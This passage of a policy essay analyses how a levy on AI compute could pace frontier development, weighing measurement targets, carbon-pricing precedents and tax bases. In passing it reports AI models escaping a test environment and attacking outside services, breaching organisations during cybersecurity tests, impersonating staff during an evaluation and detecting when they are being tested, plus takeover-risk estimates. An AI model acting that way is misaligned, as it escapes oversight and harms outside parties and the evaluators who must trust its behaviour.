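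The estimates disagree mainly because the data are thin. Researchers need to know a model's training compute, capability and date, but developers often keep training compute secret. With so few models to compare, a single pair can give an absurd estimate. GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 a month later with a fifth of the compute, and a fivefold gain every month would compound to about 244 million-fold a year. More elaborate statistical models have other problems. One of Ho's assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, calculated that the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower because of this assumption. The estimates also miss much of the progress in the later stages of training, for which there is little public data on compute.

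The uncertainty greatly affects how much a levy slows progress. In every case in the table, the levy cuts physical growth from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year and leaves efficiency growth unchanged. It always removes one doubling a year, but that doubling is a smaller share of progress when efficiency grows faster.

| Efficiency growth a year | Effective growth before levy | Effective growth after levy | Slowdown |
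|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end, Epoch AI) | 10-fold | 5-fold | 30% |
| 3-fold (illustration) | 15-fold | 7.5-fold | 26% |
| 10-fold (best guess, Epoch AI) | 50-fold | 25-fold | 18% |
| 50-fold (high end, Epoch AI) | 250-fold | 125-fold | 13% |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 300-fold | 150-fold | 12% |

Some efficiency gains seem to depend on growth in compute itself, which favours a compute target because slower growth in compute would slow those gains too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute for the same result, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it needed 26 times as much. Part of what looks like a steady stream of inventions may therefore be one invention whose advantage grows as runs get larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications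 of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that without growth in compute, the apparent improvement would have been much smaller.

A rough calculation suggests how much this could help. In that comparison, 30 times as much compute raised the Transformer's advantage about 4-fold. At the same rate, 5-fold yearly growth in compute would by itself make efficiency grow about 2-fold a year, and 2.5-fold growth would make it grow about 1.5-fold. Efficiency growth in the illustration would then fall from 3-fold to about 2.2-fold. Effective compute would grow 5.6-fold, and the slowdown would be 36 per cent rather than 26 per cent.

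Relying on this would be unwise, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and Grok 4's training run was about 500 million times larger. Ho also doubts that scale explains everything, because capabilities kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better training data is the more likely cause, and a levy on compute may do little to slow improvements in data. But developers test new ideas by running large experiments, and felipecalerof notes that some ideas, such as training models to reason, would not have worked on small models. There is not yet enough evidence to say whether a levy would speed up efficiency gains or slow them down.

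### A target on effective compute

An authority could include efficiency in the target by aiming for effective compute to grow 7.5-fold a year and tightening the limit on physical compute whenever efficiency improved. This target would be more closely linked to capability than a count of FLOP.

But the authority would have to know how fast efficiency was growing, because it would divide 7.5 by that rate to find how much physical compute could grow. If efficiency grows 2-fold a year, compute may grow 3.75-fold. If it grows 3-fold, compute may grow 2.5-fold. If it grows 10-fold, compute has to shrink by a quarter. All three efficiency growth rates lie within Ho's interval, so the same target could require anything from mild restraint to a forced contraction, depending on which estimate officials believed.

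An effective-compute target would therefore require officials to make the repeated, disputed calculations that Baumol and Oates wanted to spare them. Companies facing a levy would argue for low estimates and campaigners for high ones, and both could cite respectable research.

The target would also give developers a reason to hide better training methods, because revealing one would show the authority that it should allow less compute. The concept also fits some techniques poorly. Distillation lets a small run match what a larger model can already do, but it does not help a developer go beyond its best existing model, so counting it as an ordinary efficiency gain would overstate progress at the frontier.

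### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An authority could instead measure what the models can do. The ECI places models and tests on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. Each model gets a number for its ability and each test a number for its difficulty, and a statistical procedure adjusts these numbers until they fit the models' test scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that have no test in common, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

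The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, up from 6 points a year for earlier models that were not trained to reason. GPT-6 Astra led in mid-September 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 had taken the top places.

Progress of fourteen points a year is 3.5 points a quarter, and the margin of error in a model's score is about as large. The 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5, released in June, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is five and a half months' progress at the current rate. Scores also shift when the data change. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the data of 1 September and 162 two weeks later. In November Epoch AI moved the index to a different statistical method, which it says gives better-founded estimates of error. After such a change, an authority that had tied a levy to the old series would have to recalculate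 every past score before it could tell whether progress had sped up.

Benchmark scores measure capability less precisely as AI models approach full marks. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simple model of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A score of 50 per cent on its hardest tier locates an AI model's capability to within about 0.75 ECI points, but a score of 95 per cent locates it only to within 4 points. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests, and each new test changes the index itself.

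A model's score on the index is plausibly but only loosely linked to its risk. Epoch AI says that highly specialised models may score low despite great ability in their field, so a system built for biology or hacking could be dangerous without raising the index. A high score also does not guarantee useful work. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee.

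Timing is a bigger problem. Epoch AI can score a model only once it has access to it, but models can do harm before they are released. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, a group of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services. A developer could meet a target for released models by keeping its best ones for internal use. A levy would also take time to have an effect. Denain and Wu's accounting matches research spending with models released a quarter later, and large data centres take about two years to build.

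Developers now want high scores and sometimes train their models to do well on particular tests, but a levy that rose with the index would give them a reason to want low scores. Some scores come from the developers' own reports, so the authority would have to run the tests itself.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete. It takes a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80 per cent of the time in a stricter version. The result, called a time horizon, is in hours of human work, which makes it easier to understand than an ECI point.

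Estimates of the time horizon's growth differ widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* and IFP both give a doubling time of about seven months, or a little over 3-fold growth a year. METR's own table in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024, or about 17-fold a year. Most of the difference comes from the period covered, but an authority would have to decide which rate was normal before it could set a slower one as its target.

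The horizon is also hard to measure for the most capable models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half. Its true horizon might be 20 hours or 200. An authority would therefore lack a reliable measurement just as the most capable models arrived, and it could not tell whether a higher levy had slowed them.

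METR can add longer tasks, but people have to do them first. A 160-hour task takes one person four working weeks, and a horizon that doubles every 89 days goes from 16 hours to 160 in under ten months. METR would have to add tasks constantly, which would be expensive. Results on tidy software tasks are also weak evidence about persuasion or biology, so the horizon works better as one piece of evidence among several than as the quantity used to adjust a levy.

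### Self-rated automation

Automation of AI research has perhaps the closest link to the fear of progress running out of control, because each generation of AI systems could speed up the development of the next. Anthropic publishes a measure of this automation, the R&D Automation Index. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from below 1 per cent in February.

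A change that large is probably more than noise. But Anthropic made the ratings with its own models, and the index covers only Anthropic. That may be good enough for informing the public, but it would not be for a tax, because the taxpayer would be rating itself. A developer could lower its score without slowing its research by having an employee approve each step, so that a person officially led the project.

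Independent test results also differ somewhat from the company's. IFP reports that Anthropic's recent Mythos models set a new, higher trend for capability growth on Anthropic's own tests, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. More automation may not speed up progress, or its effect may not have appeared yet.

Bills might be more reliable than ratings because an auditor can check them, although rising spending could reflect waste as well as useful research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents is doubling roughly every month. A levy on research compute should restrain this spending somewhat, since agents run on compute. But it might also encourage a developer to give agents a larger share of its remaining compute if they had become its most productive researchers.

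### Counts of safety incidents

Incidents come closest to the harm itself, and for that reason they might seem the best target. The difficulty is that an authority sees only the incidents that someone reports:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share reported.

Suppose there are 100 incidents in one year and companies report 60 per cent of them. The next year there are 150, but companies report only 30 per cent. Recorded incidents fall from 60 to 45 while actual incidents rise by half. An authority that relied on the record would lower the levy when it should raise it. Tying the levy to the count would also give companies a financial reason not to report incidents, which could cause this kind of fall in reporting.

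Recent disclosures show how misleading it can be to count incidents by the date they are disclosed. After OpenAI's incident in July, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute reported smaller incidents of their own. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates the earliest of Anthropic's cases to April. A count by disclosure date would have shown few incidents in the spring and a sudden rise in the summer.

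There is also no agreed unit for counting incidents. Epoch AI disclosed in November that agents in another organisation's safety evaluation had probed its website and impersonated its staff. Epoch counted three events, but someone else might reasonably have counted one. Either count would give this case at least as much weight as OpenAI's far more serious incident.

Surveys don't depend on companies. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But most cybercrime has nothing to do with frontier research, so the levy could barely change this share. A small number of incidents is also weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, which may come without a series of smaller incidents first. IFP's proposal that Congress require incident reporting is still worthwhile, because investigators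 can learn from a single case even without a reliable total.

### A compute target with periodic revision

No candidate passes all five tests, but an authority can use different measures for different purposes. It can adjust the levy each quarter to keep physical compute on its path, and revise the path less often, using capability results. The quarterly decisions then depend on a quantity that companies can report quickly, and the disputed estimates are used only when the authority revises the path.

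The illustration shows how a revision would work. It assumes that the ECI rises in proportion to the number of doublings in effective compute, and that 15-fold growth corresponds to today's 14 points a year. If the levy holds physical growth to 2.5-fold and efficiency still grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold and the index should rise by 10.4 points a year. If efficiency grows 4-fold instead, the index should rise by 11.9 points. Officials who saw 11.9 could conclude that efficiency growth had sped up and lower the path for physical growth to about 1.9-fold, which would bring effective growth back to 7.5-fold.

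The signal in this example is only 1.5 points a year, about half the error on a single leading model. A chance error of 3 points would lead officials to cut physical growth to 1.4-fold needlessly. A trend through many models is more accurate than a comparison of two, but it takes time to establish, so a revision every two years is more realistic than one every quarter. In the meantime, developers could make considerable progress through efficiency. A sudden, simultaneous jump in several independent measures could justify an earlier revision. felipecalerof also proposes combining several signs of acceleration, including growth in the ECI and the share of compute used by AI systems doing internal research.

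The total research compute of the largest developers is the best target for this arrangement. It changes more smoothly than the size of the largest training run and is harder to evade by rearranging work inside a company, but measuring it requires a reporting system that does not yet exist.

| Candidate | Latest figure and error | Measurable | Timely | Linked to risk | Responds to levy | Hard to manipulate |
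|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | 5-fold a year (4 to 6) | Yes, with reporting | Moves in jumps | Partly; efficiency erodes the link | Yes | Partly; distillation |
| Total research compute | No reliable total; spending on all compute up 3-fold (OpenAI) and 4-fold (Anthropic) a year | Yes, with reporting | Yes | Partly; efficiency erodes the link | Yes | Partly; relabelling |
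| Effective compute | Efficiency growth 10-fold a year (2 to 50) | No | No | More closely | Uncertain | No |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year; about ±3 points on leading models | Roughly | Only after release | Partly; general ability | Late and indirectly | Partly; withheld models |
| METR's time horizon | No reliable figure above 16 hours | Not for the best models | Only after testing | Partly; mostly software | Late and indirectly | Partly |
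| R&D Automation Index | 26 per cent at Anthropic; no independent check | Self-rated | Fairly | Closely, for runaway progress | Uncertain | No |
| Safety incidents | No reliable total | No | Often months late | Directly, but rare | Hardly | No |

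## Setting the target's level without a damage estimate

An authority that targets the research compute of the largest developers has to decide how fast that compute may grow. The obvious objection to the standards-and-charges approach is that choosing sensibly between 2-fold and 4-fold growth requires some view of how much damage the growth does, so the method seems to depend on an unstated version of the estimate it was supposed to avoid.

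### The price hidden in a target

In the example of firms X and Y, a charge of about 91 halved the total discharge to 100 units, so the last unit the firms gave up cost about 91. If officials believe that 100 is the right total, they must also believe that this unit did about 91 worth of harm. If they think it did only 45 worth, they should have cut only 50 units. Likewise, in the proof by Baumol and Oates, the charge that meets a limit equals the limit's shadow price, the amount society would save if the limit were one unit looser.

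Baumol and Oates conceded most of this and called the arbitrary standard the most disturbing aspect of their procedure. They replied that nearly all public goods raise the same difficulty. No market shows what another police officer or another mile of flood wall is worth, so governments decide by voting, and the result is at best roughly right. Where the harm is plain and cheap to reduce, they thought it "a kind of perverse perfectionism" to reject a standard because it might miss the optimum.

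That is a good answer to someone who rejects every target for lack of a damage estimate, since that objection would also rule out most public spending. It helps less with choosing between two targets. In comments on a draft California report about frontier models, LawAI compares thresholds for AI to a speed limit, which could just as well be 66 miles an hour as 65. But traffic engineers have seen enough crashes to know roughly how 65 differs from 130, while nobody has comparable knowledge of how 2-fold growth in compute differs from 4-fold growth.

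The reply is stronger when officials can revise the target. In a footnote, Baumol and Oates extended their idea of tightening a standard that is cheap to meet. If officials tighten the standard whenever they have reason to think the marginal benefit exceeds the marginal cost, and they are usually right, they will reach the same outcome as a Pigouvian tax, at least if there is only one optimum.

Before the levy starts, a legislature has to guess both what a slowdown costs and what it is worth. Once the charge has settled at 91, the legislature knows roughly what the next unit of slowdown would cost and only has to judge whether the harm avoided is greater. It doesn't have to decide whether that harm is 120 or 1,000, because either figure justifies a tighter target.

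It must still believe that the harm exceeds 91, and a low cost alone is not evidence of that. An AI target might also look cheap to meet because developers had found a way around it, in which case officials should improve the measurement before changing the target. Later revisions cannot make up for a first target so loose that it allowed a catastrophe.

### The same dispute over carbon

Climate economists have argued for years about whether to base a carbon price on estimated damage or on a chosen target, even though they have far better data than exists for AI. The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, so it corresponds to the Pigouvian rate. A target-consistent value is the price that would cut emissions enough to meet a target a government has already chosen.

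In 2009 Britain stopped basing its carbon values on estimated damage and began basing them on the cost of the cuts needed to meet its legally binding targets. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025), one reason was that the social cost of carbon depends on highly uncertain estimates of damage. The government's guidance, *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021), sets a central value for 2040, calculates the values for other years from it using a growth rate of 1.5 per cent a year, and provides for a review every five years. The central value is £273 a tonne for 2025 and rises to £398 by 2050, in 2022 prices. Because future technology costs are uncertain, the range extends 50 per cent either side of the central value, from about £137 to £410 a tonne for 2025.

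The 2021 revision of Britain's carbon values shows how much the price depends on the target. BEIS's *Carbon values literature review* describes how Britain had until then used a market price for industries in the emissions trading scheme and a price consistent with its emissions target for everything else. The revision raised the second price, for 2020, from about £70 a tonne to about £240. The increase came from a stricter target rather than a higher estimate of damage, as Parliament had replaced the goal of cutting emissions by 80 per cent with one of net zero, and from new official estimates of what the cuts would cost.

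Kaufman and colleagues proposed a similar approach for the United States in *A Near-Term to Net Zero Alternative to the Social Cost of Carbon for Setting Carbon Prices* (2020). They choose a date for net-zero emissions, draw a path to it, and use a model of the energy system to find the price that would keep emissions on that path for roughly the next decade. They would repeat the exercise regularly, so they don't have to guess today what it will cost to remove the last tonne in 2050. For a 2050 target, they estimated a price of 34 to 64 dollars a tonne in 2025 and 77 to 124 dollars in 2030. The choice of date affects the price more than the model does. Their central price for 2025 was 32 dollars for a 2060 target and 93 dollars for a 2040 target.

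Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz argued more broadly in *The Social Cost of Carbon, Risk, Distribution, Market Failures* (2021) that the models behind the social cost of carbon omit or understate the worst outcomes, which are the main reason to act. They concluded that a government should choose a temperature limit that keeps those outcomes unlikely, then find the prices and other policies that would meet it. A commission they led in 2017 put the price consistent with the Paris Agreement at 50 to 100 dollars a tonne by 2030.

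In *Keep Climate Policy Focused on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2021), Joseph Aldy, Matthew Kotchen, Robert Stavins and James Stock argued against using a target-consistent price to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost. An agency needs to know the value of the damage the regulation prevents, they argued, and a target-consistent price doesn't measure that. If solar panels become cheaper, the price needed to reach net zero falls, although each tonne emitted does as much harm as before. They also objected that politicians choose such targets without openly comparing costs and benefits.

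Their first point matters less for a levy, because its rate only has to bring about the target, not measure a benefit. Their second point applies in full. But the American damage estimates have also involved plenty of political judgement. The federal figure was at most about 7 dollars a tonne under the first Trump administration and 51 dollars under President Biden, and in 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency raised its own figure to 190 dollars. Much of the change came from decisions about how heavily to discount future harm and whether to count harm outside the United States.

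Britain still uses its target-consistent values. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group that had produced the federal estimates, and that May his budget office told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law plainly required it.

Warming depends closely on the total carbon dioxide emitted, so supporters of carbon targets could derive an emissions budget from a temperature limit. An AI authority lacks this advantage because no equivalent relationship connects a quantity of compute with a loss of control over AI.

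### What the calls for pacing ask for

In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published in late July 2026, many of the people who build frontier AI asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. They said they wanted to be able to slow AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and they named no rate. IFP calls the term "pacing" vague and notes that it could cover many policies.

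Amodei (2026) came closer to giving a number in September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

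Amodei did not derive the year or two from anything, and people who share his worry want very different amounts of time. Lifland (2026), a member of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

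### Turning time into a growth rate

Still, "a year or two" is a figure that a legislature can debate, and simple arithmetic turns it into a target. Suppose that research compute would grow 5-fold a year without a levy, which is the rate Epoch AI estimates for the largest training runs, and that it would reach a dangerous level in three years. It would by then have risen 5 × 5 × 5 = 125-fold. To spread the same rise over four years, the authority must hold growth to 3.3-fold a year, and over five years to 2.6-fold. In general, if compute grows g-fold a year and would reach the dangerous level in T years, a delay of D years requires

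target growth = g^(T / (T + D)).

The authority needs some idea of when developers would reach the dangerous level, but it doesn't need to know how much harm that level would do. The table shows how the target depends on when developers would reach the dangerous level.

| Time left at 5-fold growth | Target for one extra year | Target for two extra years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2-fold a year | 1.7-fold a year |
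| 3 years | 3.3-fold a year | 2.6-fold a year |
| 5 years | 3.8-fold a year | 3.2-fold a year |

A growth target delays the dangerous level in proportion to the time left before developers would otherwise reach it. At 3.3-fold growth a year, developers take 16 months to do what they would otherwise have done in 12. If the dangerous level turned out to be one year away instead of three, the authority would gain four months rather than the planned year. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. If that is the critical level, gaining an extra year would require limiting growth to between 1.7-fold and 2.2-fold, which is much stricter than his phrase suggests.

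The conversion leaves out algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, the 3.3-fold target gains only about six months, and gaining a full year requires limiting compute growth to about 2.5-fold a year, the rate in the earlier illustrations. The conversion also treats progress as a steady function of compute, although AI systems that do more of the research themselves could speed up progress.

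Lifland's estimates show how much a nominal delay can differ from the actual delay in AI progress. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Delaying a single large training run by six weeks while research continued would gain only two or three days of delay. These are medians of wide ranges from a speculative model, but there is a plausible reason for the difference, which is that developers who can't start a large training run can still run experiments.

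### When the extra time comes

The value of a delay can depend on when it occurs. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that a constant restriction produces most of its delay while models are still relatively weak. Delay is more valuable later, when the risk is higher and the models are good enough to help with safety research.

Suppose compute takes five years to reach the 125-fold rise. If it grows 2.6-fold every year, the last fivefold increase takes 20 months. If it grows 5-fold a year for two years and then 1.7-fold a year for three, the last fivefold increase takes three years. The second path leaves most of the extra time for the stronger models, but only if officials have guessed the dangerous level correctly and a later government keeps its predecessor's promise to become strict. felipecalerof sensibly concludes that nobody can time a pause precisely,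 and prefers caps that rise at an adjustable rate or taxes with a variable one.

Other countries limit how much time a national target can gain. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American developers stopped altogether, and therefore that the United States could gain at most about a year on its own. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is somewhat more optimistic. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, or would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not closely follow the Americans, and argues that limits on compute would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. On either estimate, gaining two years would probably require an international agreement.

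Finally, a target delays AI progress only while it remains in force. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* discusses the danger that chips pile up during an international slowdown, so that progress becomes far faster if the agreement collapses. That faster progress could cancel much of the delay.

### Targets tied to safety

Extra time helps only if people use it well, so several proposals would tie the speed of development directly to safety. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, gives the basic reason, which is that safety progress takes time and developers may not have enough of it at each stage. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published an appeal for frontier laboratories to work together until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of their race for capability.

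That condition describes the purpose better than any number of years, but no one could apply it as it stands. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides at least a rough scale for capability, but there is none for safety, and without a common unit officials cannot say that one has overtaken the other.

The AI Futures Project suggests measuring effort instead. Under one of its options, a developer would have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Officials would adjust these shares as they measured the models' capabilities. Developers would have to publish the results of the safety work and most of its code. Auditors would not have to judge what counts as safety, because a company that used the safety share for ordinary research would bear the whole cost of work that benefited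 its rivals. Auditors can verify that a company follows these rules, but using 25 per cent of its compute for safety research might make its models very little safer.

The group's preferred long-term target is a limit on risk. It supposes that unrestrained development carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover and that the United States could lower this to about 40 per cent while staying ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this means a limit of roughly 1 per cent per company per month. If each company used its full allowance for 18 months, the combined chance would be 42 per cent, close to the 40 per cent target. Over three years, however, the same monthly limit would allow a combined chance of about two thirds, so the limit has to become stricter the longer development lasts.

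The larger problem is that this target requires the estimate that the standards-and-charges approach is meant to avoid, because outside assessors would have to put a probability on catastrophe for every company every month. The AI Futures Project admits that such judgements are subjective, that companies would press the assessors to find little risk, and that a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

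Evaluation capacity is a better candidate, because it concerns what testers can do now. An authority might allow 2.5-fold growth in compute until independent evaluators could reliably test the strongest existing models, and faster growth after that. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under this rule, the testers' inability to determine whether it was safe would have kept compute growth at 2.5-fold.

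A government could also shorten the slowdown by paying for better tests. IFP wants Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, which is tiny compared with what developers spend on compute. But better tests might reliably show that a model is dangerous, and the authority would then need a reason to keep growth slow even though testing had caught up. The rule should therefore require both that evaluators can test the models and that the models pass.

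### The case against any slowdown

Some people have a serious argument for setting no target at all. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay, and their deaths would matter as much as deaths in a catastrophe. If the delay cost society one trillion dollars' worth of benefits, it would have to lower the probability of the illustrative 100-trillion-dollar catastrophe by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's figures would think a delay could easily do that, but someone who puts the whole risk below 1 per cent would have to reject the delay.

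The extra time might also achieve little. Amodei says that current models are an almost endless source of insight into alignment, but he can't show how much safer a year of studying them would make the next ones. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* criticizes him for never explaining why he believes developers can build AI safely at all. Its writer wants more caution, but this criticism also weakens the case for any particular delay.

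Baumol and Oates's defence of arbitrary standards also gives the opponents some support, because it relies on collective choice, and more than 1,200 employees are not an electorate. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, which gives a legislature reason to consider a target but does not establish what the target should be.

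A government that is unconvinced could still set a target at the present trend. It would allow 5-fold growth and charge the levy only if growth exceeded that. IFP's version of pacing is similar. It would take effect only once automated research crossed a threshold chosen in advance, and it could permit much faster progress than today's. A target set at the present trend provides no extra time if the trend itself is dangerous. But it costs developers little beyond the reporting, and the authority would already have the figures and legal powers it needed if the evidence changed.

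## Choosing what to charge and who pays

Once a legislature has chosen a growth path for the largest developers' research compute, it has to decide what to tax. It could tax research compute directly, or it could tax something easier to meter, such as chips or electricity, and adjust the rate until research compute is on its path.

### Why the tax base can differ from the target

Baumol and Oates already separated the two in their river example. The standard applies to the water, but each firm pays for the waste that leaves its own pipe, because officials cannot tell whose waste used up which part of the river's oxygen. This works because less waste reliably means cleaner water. In general,

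target = tax base × amount of the target per unit of the base.

A levy on compute reduces the total used, but developers may devote a larger share of what remains to the research the authority wants to limit. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for research and 50 for customers. The government taxes all 100, and the developer cuts back to 80. With the same split, research would fall to 40 units. But if the developer values research most, it might keep 48 units for research and leave 32 for customers. Research then falls by 4 per cent and service to customers by 36 per cent. Research compute is still above the target path, so the authority raises the levy again, and customers bear most of the next cut too.

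The authority may eventually reach its target, but not cheaply. The least-cost theorem applies to whatever the government charges for, so a uniform charge on all compute reduces total compute at the lowest cost, but this may be an expensive way to reduce research.

A base that is too narrow can be worse. If the levy applies only to final training runs, developers can shrink those runs and do more experiments instead. Total research compute might then stay the same, however high the rate is.

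The table compares five possible bases for a levy meant to slow frontier development.

| Tax base | Who pays | Meter | What escapes | Harmless uses affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Data-centre operators or importers | Sales and customs records | Chips already installed, if the levy applies only to purchases | Customer services and scientific computing |
| Data-centre electricity | Data-centre operators | Electricity meters | Growth in calculation per kilowatt-hour | All cloud computing, including ordinary websites |
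| Training FLOP | Developers | Logs of each training run | Experiments, which use most research compute | Adapting existing models; scientific models |
| Research compute | Developers | Logs of all research, checked against total compute | Research disguised as customer service | Safety research |
| Tokens sold to users | Users, through the seller | Customers' bills | Training, experiments and internal use | Almost all everyday use of AI |

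### Chips and electricity

Advanced chips are easy to count because few companies make them. A tax on purchases doesn't cover chips that are already installed, although this matters less while developers are growing fast. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, so about three quarters of what it had at the end of the year was new. The larger problem for an adjustable levy is that a higher rate would affect only later purchases, and companies that expected the increase would stock up first. A yearly charge on every installed chip would avoid both problems.

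Neither version distinguishes research from other uses. OpenAI devoted about half of its compute to research in 2025. If each of the five largest developers does the same, and together they use less than half of the world's AI compute, less than a quarter of the chips under a worldwide levy would be used for the research it was meant to slow.

Electricity is the easiest option to meter, since utilities already bill for it. Faivre and Cen point out that an electricity tax would cover training, customer use and a company's own sites. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes an earlier proposal to charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and argues that it would penalise clean power as much as dirty power and encourage companies to relocate. Of these two objections, only relocation matters for a levy meant to slow AI.

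But electricity is a small part of the cost of AI compute, so the rate would have to be very high. Suppose that one AI chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, and that the chip rents for 2 dollars an hour. A tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about 7 cents an hour, or less than 4 per cent. A levy equal to 50 per cent of the price of compute would require a tax of about 71 cents per kilowatt-hour, and data centres that store hospital records or run shops' websites would pay it too.

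Electricity also becomes a worse proxy every year. *AI Cap-and-Trade* cites an estimate that the energy used to train frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2020, while Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute at 5-fold a year. These figures suggest that the compute obtained from each unit of energy roughly doubles every year. A developer could therefore double its compute in a year without using more electricity, and the tax would give it a further reason to buy more efficient chips.

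felipecalerof makes a related argument against a moratorium on data centres. It would restrict services to customers as much as research, and would also hold back specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses comparatively little risk.

### Tokens sold to users

AI companies charge many business customers by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word, so a token tax would be easy to add to existing bills. It would cover the answers customers pay for but none of the training. *AI Cap-and-Trade* estimates that OpenAI uses about 10²⁷ FLOP a year to answer prompts, about twice as much as Grok 4's training run used.

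felipecalerof rejects a flat token tax as a remedy for catastrophic risk because that risk comes mostly from more capable models, not from wider use of existing ones. The post concedes that lower sales would leave developers less money for research. In the short run, though, the tax might have the opposite effect. A developer that had already paid for its chips and lost customers to the tax could use the idle chips for experiments.

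Companies can also avoid a token tax by running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. This limits how high the rate can go. For job losses, felipecalerof proposes a tax that rises with the capability of the model in use, provided that more capable models turn out to replace more workers. That is a reasonable way to slow the spread of AI at work, but it is a separate levy with a different purpose.

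### Training runs and research compute

A charge on training FLOP falls on the right companies, but final runs are only a small part of their research. It also needs an exemption for small runs. Faivre and Cen note that almost every company building a product on someone else's model trains that model further, so a tax on all training would discourage useful adaptation. But they also call size thresholds brittle, because companies would restructure to avoid them.

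How the levy treats the threshold can make this worse. If a developer pays nothing on a run of 100 units but pays the levy on all 101 units of a slightly larger run, developers near the threshold will stop at 100. Charging only for units above 100 removes this jump in the bill, although a developer can still pay less by splitting its work into several smaller runs.

Research compute is a better base for the target chosen earlier, because that target is itself an amount of research compute. felipecalerof would include in the base what a company spends on using other developers' models for research, so that it couldn't avoid the levy by buying in research. Safety research is the main harmless use that the levy would hit. A government could give a tax credit for it, but every developer would then want to call its work safety research. Limiting the credit to work that the developer publishes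 in full, as the AI Futures Project suggests for its own scheme, would reduce that temptation.

A percentage charge is hard to apply to a developer that runs its own data centre, because it doesn't buy its compute at a market price. Faivre and Cen conclude that a tax on companies' own use would have to be a fixed amount per unit. A fixed amount becomes a larger percentage of the price as compute gets cheaper. If a dollar bought 49 per cent more performance after a year, the price per FLOP would have fallen by about a third, and a charge that began at 50 per cent of the price would end the year at about 75 per cent. The authority could avoid this by publishing a market price per FLOP each quarter and setting the charge as a percentage of that.

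### Sammet and Wale's data tax

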